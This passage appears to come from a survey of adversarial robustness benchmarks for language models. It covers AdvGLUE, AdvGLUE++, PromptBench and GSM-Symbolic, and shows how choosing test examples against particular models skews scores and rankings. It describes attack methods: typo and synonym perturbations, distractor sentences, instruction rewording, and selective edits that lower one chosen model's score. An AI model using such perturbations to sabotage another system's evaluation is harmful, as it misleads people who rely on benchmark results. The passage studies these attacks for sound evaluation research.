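An attack program usually needs a model to attack. Wang and colleagues used three stand-ins, called surrogate models, and trained them on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models working together. An automatically altered question then had to pass three filters:

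1. **Transfer.** A question that fooled one surrogate also had to fool the other two.
2. **Closeness.** A word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. In an 18-word sentence, that allows two changes (11%) but not three (17%). For new sentence structures, a program measured similarity in meaning, and the team kept the closest versions.
3. **Human agreement.** Five crowdworkers answered each altered question. At least four had to agree, and their answer had to match the original label.

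The crowdworkers first had to get 85% right on a batch of ordinary GLUE questions. Of 100 who tried each task, 70 qualified for SST-2 but only 33 for MNLI.

Three measures describe the results:

attack success rate = altered questions the model gets wrong / original questions it gets right

curated success rate = altered questions the model gets wrong that also pass the filters / original questions it gets right

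filter rate = 1 − (curated success rate / attack success rate)

For every 1,000 SST-2 reviews that a surrogate had classified correctly, typos changed the answer on about 881 (an attack success rate of 88.08%), and about 89 of those passed the filters (a curated success rate of 8.85%). The filters therefore removed about 90% of the successful attacks (the filter rate). The curated success rate was below 11% for every automatic attack on every task.

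### How many attacks were really invalid

Wang and colleagues summarised this by saying that around 90% of the attacks changed the meaning or misled human annotators. Their own breakdown does not support that figure, because most of the discarded questions never reached an annotator. This table shows what happened to the successful attacks of two kinds, in per cent:

| Outcome | Typos, SST-2 | Similar words, SST-2 | Similar words, MNLI |
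|---|---|---|---|
| Did not fool all the surrogates | 64.9 | 63.6 | 43.2 |
| Changed too many words | 22.4 | 11.1 | 45.9 |
| Annotators disagreed with each other | 2.3 | 10.6 | 6.4 |
| Annotators agreed on a new label | 0.5 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Kept | 10.0 | 9.4 | 2.5 |

A question with a typo that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can still be fair, so validity is better measured by the share of reviewed questions that annotators rejected. In SST-2, they rejected 22% of questions with typos and 63% of those with similar-word substitutions. In MNLI, they rejected 78% of those with similar-word substitutions. Across all five word-level attacks, the average rejection rate was between 53% and 71%, depending on the task.

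Even these figures may not apply to automatic attacks in general. If an attack accidentally changes the correct answer, good models will give the new one, so the altered example is especially likely to pass the transfer filter. The annotators therefore probably saw a higher proportion of invalid examples than the attacks produced. The 15% limit has the opposite effect because it removes the most heavily altered text.

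Whatever the exact share, it is large enough to distort results from unchecked attacks. Suppose an attack changes a model's answer on 600 of 1,000 questions, but the correct answer has also changed on 200 of those 600. The model has made 400 mistakes, but an automatic score will count 600 and make the model look more fragile than it is.

The martial-arts example in the first table is one such case that passed all the filters. The original questions were about learning MMA at 26 and at 24, so they were not duplicates. The paraphrasing program changed 26 to 24, and both questions are now about the same age. "Duplicates" looks like the right answer, but AdvGLUE counts it as wrong. "Infected your life" is also a doubtful substitute for "influenced your life".

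The human scores do not show how common such errors are. Wang and colleagues report human accuracy of 85% to 92%, depending on the task, on the automatic attacks they kept. They calculated this by comparing the answer of one randomly chosen annotator out of five with the majority's. But they kept only questions on which at least four of the five annotators agreed, so this method should give at least 80% or so whatever the questions are like. A fairer test would have used a new group of people.

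### Scores of the 2021 models

The team trained six models on ordinary GLUE data and tested them on both versions. The scores are averages over the five tasks:

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 33.6 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 |

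AdvGLUE revealed differences between models that GLUE no longer showed. Excluding BERT, the models' scores were within 3 points of each other on GLUE but spread over 19 points on AdvGLUE. The ranking also changed, with ELECTRA falling from first on GLUE to second from last on AdvGLUE. However, a model's rank on AdvGLUE may also depend on how similar it is to the surrogate models used to generate the adversarial examples.

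BERT scored below 50% on SST-2, QNLI and RTE, where guessing would get about 50%. It can do worse than guessing because the automatic attacks were chosen for having fooled three similar models. The score therefore doesn't measure how often a typo or a synonym would fool BERT in ordinary use. The low curated success rates suggest that small, valid changes that fool several models are fairly rare, at least with one attempt per question.

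Wang and colleagues also tested training methods meant to make models more robust. SMART and FreeLB expose a model to small shifts in the numbers that represent its input, and InfoBERT uses ideas from information theory. SMART raised RoBERTa's average from 50.2 to 53.7 but lowered BERT's from 33.7 to 30.3. RoBERTa scored 50.5 with FreeLB and 46.0 with InfoBERT. A better base model helped more than any of these methods, as DeBERTa without them scored more than 10 points higher than ordinary RoBERTa.

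The scores also varied by kind of change:

| Kind of change | Questions | BERT | T5 | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 933 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 74.9 |
| Words with similar vectors | 431 | 42.0 | 60.0 | 65.1 |
| New sentence structure | 672 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 57.4 |
| Distracting additions | 1,013 | 24.2 | 42.2 | 47.2 |
| CheckList cases | 303 | 16.3 | 69.0 | 45.1 |
| Number problems | 194 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 52.1 |
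| Adversarial NLI pairs | 193 | 13.5 | 17.1 | 22.8 |
| Jia and Liang's distractors | 57 | 10.5 | 52.6 | 54.4 |

The team concluded that human-written items were the hardest. This holds overall, but T5 did better on the human-written CheckList cases than on any other kind. Scores in different rows are also only roughly comparable, because guessing gets about a third right on the number problems and Adversarial NLI pairs, which have three possible answers, and about half right on most of the other tasks, which have two.

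Typos were the hardest word-level change for BERT and the easiest for DeBERTa, so newer models were already handling them better. Distracting additions, such as a web address or "and true is true", remained difficult for every model. Mislabelling is unlikely to explain this, because these additions do not change what a sentence means.

### ChatGPT on the public questions

Wang and colleagues kept the test set private, so developers had to upload a model to get a score. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial chatbot, but the team had also published a development set with about a tenth of the data, which later studies used.

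Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT 576 of these public questions without training it on the tasks. They report an "attack success rate", which is simply the error rate, since they list random guessing at 50% with two answers and 66.7% with three. ChatGPT's accuracy was therefore 60.1% on SST-2, 82.0% on QQP, 67.8% on MNLI, 65.5% on QNLI and 75.3% on RTE. It beat the nine other models on all five tasks. Because the study has no scores on the unaltered questions, it can't show how many of ChatGPT's errors came from the changes.

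Most of the other models scored close to chance, which the study took as a sign of adversarial vulnerability. But at least two of them, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and BLOOM (176 billion), apparently gave the same answer to every question in a task, and would probably have done so without any typos or distractors. Their error rates were identical on every task, including 48.7% on SST-2, 59.0% on QQP and 56.8% on RTE. The public SST-2 questions consist of 72 negative and 76 positive sentences, so a program that always answered "positive" would be wrong 48.6% of the time. Always answering "duplicates" on QQP and "entailment" on RTE gives the other two figures.

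Memorised answers could also have raised these scores, because GLUE's development sets were already public and AdvGLUE keeps their labels.

### AdvGLUE++ and attacks on newer models

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a wide-ranging assessment of GPT models, compares the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE with their accuracy on the matching GLUE questions, which shows how much the adversarial changes reduce accuracy. It also examines whether different task descriptions and system prompts make the models more robust.

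AdvGLUE's attacks had targeted BERT and RoBERTa, so *DecodingTrust* added AdvGLUE++, a set with attacks on chat models. According to *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), AdvGLUE++ uses the same five kinds of word-level attack against the open models Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, which have 7 to 13 billion parameters. The attacks use the probabilities these models give to each possible answer. *aiXamine* uses a version with 38,054 questions, about 66 times as many as the public part of AdvGLUE.

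Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, measured how far several Llama 2 models fell between GLUE and AdvGLUE++. These are the drops in percentage points:

| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion parameters | 0.1 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| The same, after training on mathematics | 34.5 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| Chat, 7 billion | 22.1 | 34.5 | 17.7 |
| Base, 13 billion | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
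| Chat, 13 billion | 41.6 | 32.6 | 31.4 |

They concluded that chat models are generally more vulnerable than base models because they have learned to follow instructions. But a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the starting accuracy. A model that guesses on the original questions will also guess on the altered ones, so its drop will be about zero. The smallest base model may have done badly on both versions of SST-2, and its training on mathematics may have helped it answer the ordinary questions, leaving room for its accuracy to fall on the altered ones.

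The same problem affects their finding that compressing a model tends to make it more robust. One heavily compressed model scored 3.5 points higher on altered SST-2 sentences than on the originals. It may have become harder to fool or largely lost the ability to do the task.

### Changing the instruction

Unlike a model trained on one GLUE task, a chatbot needs instructions. PromptBench, another benchmark from 2023, tests robustness to changes in the instruction while leaving the question unchanged. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists four levels at which PromptBench makes these changes: characters, words, sentences and meaning.

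Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, took six PromptBench instructions for each of three GLUE tasks and attacked them with two programs. One changes spelling, turning "Evaluate the sentiment" into "Evaluane the sentiment", and the other replaces words, turning it into "Estimating the emotion". Neither is allowed to change the names of the possible answers. A search selects the changes that hurt performance most, so the results are close to a worst case.

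They measured the performance drop rate:

performance drop rate = 1 − (accuracy with the altered instruction / accuracy with the original)

Averaged over Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, spelling changes to the instruction caused a relative drop in score of 7.7%, and word replacements caused one of 17.4%. A model that scored 90% with the original instruction would fall to about 83% after spelling changes and 74% after word replacements. Llama 3 was much more sensitive than Flan-T5, with an average relative drop of 19.2% against 5.9%.

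Agrawal and colleagues then had each model repair the instruction before using it, repeating the process up to five times. This removed about 80% of the loss from spelling changes but only 28% of the loss from word replacements:

| Method | Spelling changes | Word replacements |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.077 | 0.174 |
| The model repairs the instruction itself | 0.015 | 0.125 |
| The same, after training on repairs | 0.030 | 0.072 |

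A misspelt word usually leaves enough of the original to recover it. Word replacements changed the instructions' meaning more, and a model can't be expected to know that "estimating the emotion" used to be "evaluate the sentiment". Part of the remaining loss may therefore come from the model responding reasonably to a different instruction, the same problem AdvGLUE's annotators found in altered questions. The extra training used 2,900 pairs of altered and original text from AdvGLUE and PromptBench, so its advantage on word replacements may partly reflect familiarity with this kind of attack.

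### Changing the source of the text

GLUE-X (2022) tests models on data from a different distribution than the usual GLUE data they were trained on, according to Wang and colleagues' ChatGPT study. Kaushik and colleagues had done the same when they tested film-review classifiers on Yelp. This method doesn't edit the questions or the instructions, so editing can't make a label wrong, although two datasets may follow different labelling conventions.

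This design depends on knowing what a model has trained on. The ChatGPT study avoided GLUE-X because ChatGPT's training data might include all of GLUE. It used newer text instead, including 331 product reviews from the online shop Flipkart. ChatGPT and a DeBERTa model with 435 million parameters both had an F1 score of 60.6 on these reviews. The study has no comparable score on reviews from a familiar source, so these results don't show whether either model's performance dropped.

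### AdvGLUE scores in 2025

Deniz and colleagues tested the leading chat models of early 2025 on both AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. They don't name the part of AdvGLUE they used, but its 576 questions match the public set in the ChatGPT study. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Test | ChatGPT (2023) | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE, SST-2 | 60.1 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 63.5 |
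| AdvGLUE, QQP | 82.0 | 71.8 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| AdvGLUE, MNLI | 67.8 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 77.7 | 74.4 |
| AdvGLUE, QNLI | 65.5 | 77.0 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 79.1 |
| AdvGLUE, RTE | 75.3 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
| AdvGLUE, average | 70.1 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 75.6 | 76.8 |
| AdvGLUE++, average | not tested | 54.1 | 55.2 | 55.8 | 57.6 |

On these figures, two years of progress added between 1 and 7 points. Scores on RTE rose a lot, but all four newer models did worse than the 2023 ChatGPT on QQP, and GPT-4o was also 17 points behind it on MNLI. The MNLI gap seems more likely to come from a difference in the prompts than from GPT-4o being so much worse at judging entailment. Deniz and colleagues required the answer to be exactly "yes", "maybe" or "no".

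The answer format probably also explains their strangest results. Two versions of Qwen2.5 trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 8% across the two tests, and one of them scored 0% on both SST-2 and RTE. Guessing would score about 50% on these tasks, and getting every question wrong would require identifying the right answers. Most likely the scoring program could not find a valid answer in what the models wrote. Deniz and colleagues instead took the low scores as evidence that this kind of training damages robustness.

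The AdvGLUE++ scores raise doubts about the test itself. The four leading models scored between 43% and 48% on its RTE questions, slightly below chance, compared with about 90% on AdvGLUE's RTE questions. Many of the "errors" could be correct answers to questions whose meaning had changed. Deniz and colleagues' account of AdvGLUE++ mentions no human check, and AdvGLUE's annotators had rejected more than half of the word-level RTE attacks they reviewed. It is also possible that attacks designed for small open models work that well on much larger ones.

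Ordinary misspellings, at least, no longer cause much trouble. Deniz and colleagues also ran a test from *DecodingTrust* that rewrites SST-2 sentences in ten ways, one of which adds misspellings and stray spaces ("refreshinly serius look at yung women"). The four models classified 92% to 95% of the misspelt sentences correctly, compared with 64% to 80% on AdvGLUE's version of SST-2. AdvGLUE also includes distractors and human-written sentences, and its automatically generated sentences are the few that fooled every surrogate model. Those sentences may be unusually disruptive, or they may have been ambiguous or badly labelled from the start. Scores on the unaltered versions would help separate these explanations, but Deniz and colleagues did not report any.

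## What choosing examples against one model does to scores and rankings

AdvGLUE, Adversarial NLI and the datasets filtered with AFLite all over-represent questions that particular models got wrong. A score on an ordinary test estimates how often a model is right, but another model's score on these datasets depends heavily on how many of the same mistakes it makes.

### A worked example

Suppose model A answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and someone builds a new test from the 100 it missed. A is certain to score 0% on it. Model B also got 900 of the original questions right. If B's errors are independent of A's, B will miss about 10 of the 100 and score 90%. If B misses exactly the same questions as A, it will score 0%. In general:

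B's score on the new test = 1 − (share of all questions that both models miss / share that A misses)

Two more models show how this affects a ranking. C is a version of A with half of A's errors and no new ones. D is a weaker model whose errors are unrelated to A's.

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 questions (%) | A's 100 errors that it shares | Score on the new test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 100 | 0 |
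| B, independent errors | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| B, same errors | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 95 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 20 | 80 |

C is the most accurate model on the full set and D is the least accurate, but D beats C by 30 points on the new test.

Some pairs of models share nearly all their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, that gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of a set of questions. Both were wrong on about 22% of them, so on a test made from either model's errors, the other would score below 1%. Most pairs overlap less. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models scored 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the questions the best model missed were answered correctly by at least one other model.

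Choosing the questions that A missed also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of the original 1,000 questions, and A gives the true answer to all 30. These answers count as errors, so all 30 questions are among the 100 that A "missed". The share of mislabelled questions rises from 3% to 30%, and a perfect model would score only 70% on the new test. The share would be even higher with a more accurate A. If A had agreed with the key on 950 questions, 30 of the remaining 50, or 60%, would be mislabelled.

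### Eighteen adversaries on the same data

Phang and colleagues measured these effects by filtering the same test questions against 18 models. They changed AFLite so that its simple classifiers learned only from training questions. AFLite then removed the test questions that were easy for those classifiers. They did this for MNLI, SNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The 18 models ranged from a very small BERT-like model to large versions of DeBERTa, and each supplied the embeddings used to filter its own version of each test. They then trained all 18 models on the unfiltered training data and compared their scores on every version of each test.

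Filtering with a stronger adversary generally left harder questions. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would score about 33%. The effect was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed well above chance.

The ranking of the models depended on which adversary was used to filter the examples. On MNLI and SNLI, filtering with the strongest adversaries changed the order greatly. On the other two datasets, better models still tended to score higher, though the exact order varied. Phang and colleagues pointed out that some of this variation could be noise. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model up or down several places.

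When Phang and colleagues tested a model on questions filtered with the same pretrained model, it almost always fell in the ranking, usually by several places. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, and no model rose. Noise does not explain this pattern. AFLite filters with simple classifiers rather than with the finished model, so the adversaries scored above zero, unlike A in the worked example, but the bias is in the same direction.

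Filtering also favoured questions that people disagree about. MNLI and SNLI come with labels from five annotators per question, so Phang and colleagues could calculate the average agreement on the questions that each adversary left:

| Adversary | Agreement on MNLI (%) | Agreement on SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (full test) | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| BERT-Base | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 75.4 | 75.0 |
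| Strongest DeBERTa | 73.2 | 73.2 |

At least three of the five had to agree before a question could enter either test, so the lowest possible figure is 60%. By contrast, agreement was about 90% on the questions the filter removed in its first round, whichever adversary was used. Some sentences can be read in two ways, so low agreement does not prove that a label is wrong. But a test that accepts only one answer to such a question partly measures whether a model's answer matches the majority's. Phang and colleagues suggested collecting more labels for these questions and having models predict the distribution of people's answers.

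They also tested the models on two datasets that people had written to fool a model. On ANLI, about half of the models trained only on SNLI and MNLI scored at chance in round 1, and nearly all did in rounds 2 and 3, apart from the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in those two rounds, scored well below chance. AdversarialQA consists of SQuAD-style questions written separately against three models (BERT, RoBERTa and an older network called BiDAF). Questions written against a stronger adversary were harder for every model, and there were again signs that they lowered the adversary's own score most. Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from these tests, because few such datasets exist and only two of their 18 models had served as adversaries in them.

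### A filter that worked for one model only

A more recent experiment shows the same dependence on the adversary in current models. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Many could be answered from the options alone, often because only one sounded like real law. To remove them, Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, each question's options without the question, eight times in random orders, and dropped any question that Haiku got right at least five times.

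This left 8,128 questions. With the question text hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on them, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. The filter had removed the clues that Haiku could use but left many that stronger models could use. Most other models could also use the clues in the rejected questions, since eleven of twelve scored between 52% and 79% on those questions with the text hidden.

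Haiku's score fell below chance because the filter kept questions on which the option Haiku tended to choose was wrong. Models that tend to choose the same options should also score lower on these questions, and Ovcharov found some evidence of this. The more often a model chose the same option as Haiku, the larger the gap between its scores on the rejected and the kept questions. The correlation was 0.89 across twelve models, but only 0.58 without one outlier that answered "A" to nearly every question.

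Someone could also exploit such differences between models deliberately. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues found in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) that small edits to test questions could lower one chosen model's score while barely affecting others, and that this sometimes changed the models' ranking. Their evidence comes from fewer than 300 questions and fairly small open models.

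### What a benchmark needs besides difficulty

In 2021, when Dynabench was new, Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed with its founders that the standard benchmarks no longer worked. They disagreed about the remedy. They argued that finding examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, and proposed four requirements instead:

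1. A model that does well on the benchmark should be good at the task in general, at least for the same kind of text.
2. The labels should be accurate and unambiguous.
3. The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference between models that matters.
4. The benchmark should expose harmful social biases and should not reward models for having them.

Adversarial collection can work against the first requirement because it removes questions that test what the adversary has already learned. In the worked example, the new test leaves out the 900 questions that A got right. Suppose one later model correctly answers 50 of the 100 questions that A got wrong, but only 600 of the other 900. A second model correctly answers 40 of the 100 and all of the 900. The first model scores higher than the second on the new test (50% against 40%) but lower on the full set (65% against 94%).

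Bowman and Dahl warned that choosing examples against one model, the adversary, rewards developers for making models that are different without being better. For example, a developer could avoid all the text the adversary learned from, so that the new model would make different mistakes. Few of those mistakes would count against it, because the test includes only questions that the adversary got wrong.

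Adversarial collection does nothing by itself for the second or fourth requirement, but it can help with the third. Telling apart models that are nearly perfect on a test takes a great many questions. Bowman and Dahl estimated that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many as detecting one from 80% to 81%. A standard calculation that treats the two models' results as independent gives a factor of about twelve, which is still a large increase. Bowman and Dahl put the cost of 500,000 carefully labelled NLI examples at over $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions. Harder questions are an obvious way to reduce that cost. But the filtered MNLI test shows that questions can be too hard, because a test on which every model scores near chance separates models no better than one on which every model scores near the ceiling.

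Bowman and Dahl preferred to keep ordinary i.i.d. tests and improve how people write and check them. They also saw promise in having experts fill the gaps in a crowdsourced test, as contrast sets do.

### Old failures reported as current ones

Low scores on difficult tests can also mislead people who read about them later. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that researchers trying to avoid hype had started to make language models sound less capable than they were. One of the main examples was Jia and Liang's study of distractor sentences. Papers were still citing it in 2020 as evidence about "current" systems, although it had tested models from before BERT. Later models did much better on the same questions. These are F1 scores:

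| Model | Year | Ordinary SQuAD | Most damaging of several added sentences | One added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Such delays were common. Bowman randomly sampled ten of a 2021 conference's papers analysing pretrained models. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. A reader of this literature would therefore compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. The difference between generations could be very large. On SuperGLUE's pronoun task, BERT did slightly worse than chance and DeBERTa scored 96%.

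Results on adversarial datasets are easy to misread because papers that cite them often omit how the questions were chosen. Bowman pointed to a 2020 paper by Talmor and colleagues that cited the ANLI results as evidence that language models ignore negation. But people wrote ANLI's test questions to make particular models fail, so a low score on them is weak evidence of how well models handle negation in general. Bowman called absolute scores on such tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

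Bowman's concern was partly practical. If researchers tell a company that its system does not understand language, and the company can see that the system works, it may also ignore their warnings about real harms such as bias. Governments and researchers will also prepare badly for more capable systems if they underestimate the ones they have. Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state three things:

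- what kind of model failed
- whether it is much less capable than the best current models
- whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one

Anyone citing BERT's 0% on the first round of ANLI, for instance, should mention that the examples were chosen because BERT got them wrong, and that BERT is long out of date.

### Using several adversaries

Supporters of adversarial collection anticipated some of these objections. Kiela and colleagues, who were already using two kinds of model for ANLI's fourth round, suggested combining many different model designs. They conceded that no set of adversaries can represent models that do not exist yet, but thought a group of good ones would approximate them reasonably well.

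Using several adversaries instead of one reduces the penalty for being an adversary, but the penalty is still large and the test is smaller. In the worked example, suppose three adversaries each answer 90% of the 1,000 questions correctly, with independent errors, and the test keeps only the questions that at least two of them miss. About 28 questions remain, roughly a quarter as many as with one adversary. Each adversary scores about 32% on these, compared with 0% when it was the only one, while an unrelated model of the same accuracy still scores 90%.

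Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured this penalty by choosing panels of models at random and letting them vote on which questions to keep. A model's own vote can never raise its score on the resulting test, because it can only help keep questions the model missed or remove ones it got right. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, a member of an eight-model panel scored 4.07 points lower than it would have if an outside model had voted in its place. With 96 models on the panel, the penalty was 0.39 points. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the penalty fell from 6.48 points with eight models to 1.03 with 64.

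The choice of panel can also affect models outside it. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other models from that family scored about 0.7 points lower on BigCodeBench than they did with a more varied panel. Li also examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose makers removed questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly. On the MMLU questions that remained, the five of those models for which Li had MMLU results did 1.68 points worse, relative to their overall scores, than similar models outside the panel. The difference ranged from a loss of 5.4 points for Llama-2-13b to a gain of 1.1 for Yi-6B. MMLU-Pro's makers also reviewed the questions after filtering, so the panel may not account for the whole effect.

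A large and varied panel therefore removes most of the direct penalty, but it does not solve the problem of wrong labels and can make it worse. Suppose again that the answer key is wrong for 30 of the 1,000 questions and that all three adversaries answer those 30 correctly. Each model then has 70 real errors among the other 970 questions. If these errors are independent, at least two of the three models will miss about 14 of the 970. All 30 mislabelled questions are also kept, so they make up about two thirds of the new test, compared with 30% when there was one adversary. Phang and colleagues likewise expected that using several adversaries would not stop the method from favouring questions with low agreement, since they had found this preference with all 18.

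Transfer filtering, as in AdvGLUE, is an even stricter version of this rule, because it keeps a question only if every surrogate model gets it wrong. In the example, all 30 mislabelled questions would pass, but on average less than one correctly labelled question would. Real models share more errors than the models in the example, so more of the correctly labelled hard questions would survive. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it tested missed 160 of more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions. On some of the 160, every model chose the same wrong option. Such a question may be worded in a way that misleads every model, or its key may be wrong, and the models' answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

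### Human checks and repeated rounds

Human checks can remove mislabelled questions, which is a good reason for ANLI and AdvGLUE to have used them. If checkers find 27 of the 30 mislabelled questions in the single-adversary example and reject nothing else, the share of mislabelled questions falls from 30% to about 4% (3 of the remaining 73). But A will still score close to zero, and B's score will still depend on how many errors it shares with A.

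Ambiguous questions are harder to deal with, because the checkers may disagree too. Bowman noted that even a careful, well-qualified person will sometimes disagree with the majority. That person would score 0% on a test made only from the questions where they disagreed.

Another reply is to keep collecting new rounds of examples against better models. Each round is still biased by the model it was collected against, but that model changes from round to round. Kiela and colleagues recommended scoring models on all the rounds together, along with any good ordinary test. This answers the objection about lost skills, since a model loses marks if it gets questions from earlier rounds wrong.

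It is less certain whether many rounds of such data lead to better models. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analysed an idealised process in which people find all the current model's errors, add them to the data and train a new model. Suppose that training always leaves an error rate of up to ε on the data used, and that the starting data resemble the full task. Three rounds can then reduce the error to roughly ε² if the models vote on each answer. With ε at 10%, that would be around 1%, ignoring constant factors. Further rounds may bring no improvement, because a new model can lose what earlier ones had learned. This is a worst-case result, so it does not contradict the steady gains that Wallace and colleagues found over 20 rounds. However, in Shirali and colleagues' simulations on SNLI and a set of images, the error also levelled off above zero, even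 though they had kept only examples that a single model could classify correctly.

Shirali and colleagues also proved that if enough of the labels are random, examples with random labels eventually make up a substantial share of the collected data. No model can learn to predict these labels, so they keep turning up as errors. The same effect appeared in the worked example, where a better adversary raised the share of mislabelled questions from 30% to 60%. Label checks therefore need to become stricter over repeated rounds as the models improve.

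### Finding faults instead of ranking models

Adversarial examples can still be used to find a model's faults. If A gets a correctly labelled question wrong, that is a real error, however other models answer it. A developer can study the 70 real errors in the example and try to fix their causes.

Bowman and Dahl also saw a place for competitions in which people try to fool several models to compare how hard each is to fool. This avoids the bias of choosing examples against a single model, because people search for each model's own mistakes. If models A and B each fail on a tenth of the valid questions that people try, finding an error will take about ten attempts with either model, whether or not they make the same mistakes. As with Meta's similar proposal for Dynabench, the people testing each model would have to be equally skilled.

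## Families of question variants and the demand to answer all of them

Researchers who fine-tuned BERT could search its training examples for shortcuts. They can rarely do this with general models such as GPT-4, whose training text is so large that it may include the test questions and their answers. Memorised answers therefore became a bigger worry, and several groups replaced fixed questions with question families. Each family contains a seed question and close variants that test the same skill with different names, numbers or images.

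Comparing a model's average accuracy on the variants with its accuracy on the originals can show whether it scores suspiciously well on the originals. Researchers can also count the families in which the model answers every question correctly, which is the same idea as contrast consistency.

### New numbers in old arithmetic problems

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school arithmetic word problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its test questions into templates, with variables in place of names and numbers. They gave each number a range and added conditions, such as that the answer must be a whole number. A program then filled in every template 50 times, which produced 5,000 new questions. In a further set, they added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. These are some of the results, in per cent:

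| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models' training data included the originals, and that models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

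Changing the numbers in a question makes a memorised answer useless, but a model that has learned the steps of a particular solution can repeat them with the new numbers. The test is therefore better at separating skill from memorised answers than from memorised methods.

### How much of the drop was real

Most of the drops were small, and 100 original questions are too few to measure them well. If Phi-3.5-mini's true accuracy were 82%, it would still score 88% or more on about 7% of random sets of 100 questions. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts 2025) reports a significance test for each of the 25 models. Only three did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better.

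Two of those four results look like copying errors. The GSM-Symbolic paper lists the same average and spread on the new questions for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also have identical figures on the new questions, which account for the one significant improvement.

Ivanova and colleagues also pointed out that the new numbers were often larger. One original problem involves 62 toys, but its template allows only totals between 100 and 500, so it can't reproduce the original. They estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting three sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%, a drop of 4.5 points. The model's total drop across the benchmark was 5.9 points. One template can't establish the average effect, but arithmetic slips could explain a good part of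 a drop that looks like a failure of reasoning.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that the drops are not significant under these statistical assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a simple problem will get it right whatever names it contains, so it makes little sense to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. They accepted that people make mistakes, but thought these were extremely rare in such easy calculations.

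Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. Their analysis accounted for the template shared by each original and its 50 variants, which makes small differences easier to detect. Eight models showed a significant drop. The variants had larger numbers on the whole, and four of the eight drops were no longer significant after adjusting for number size.

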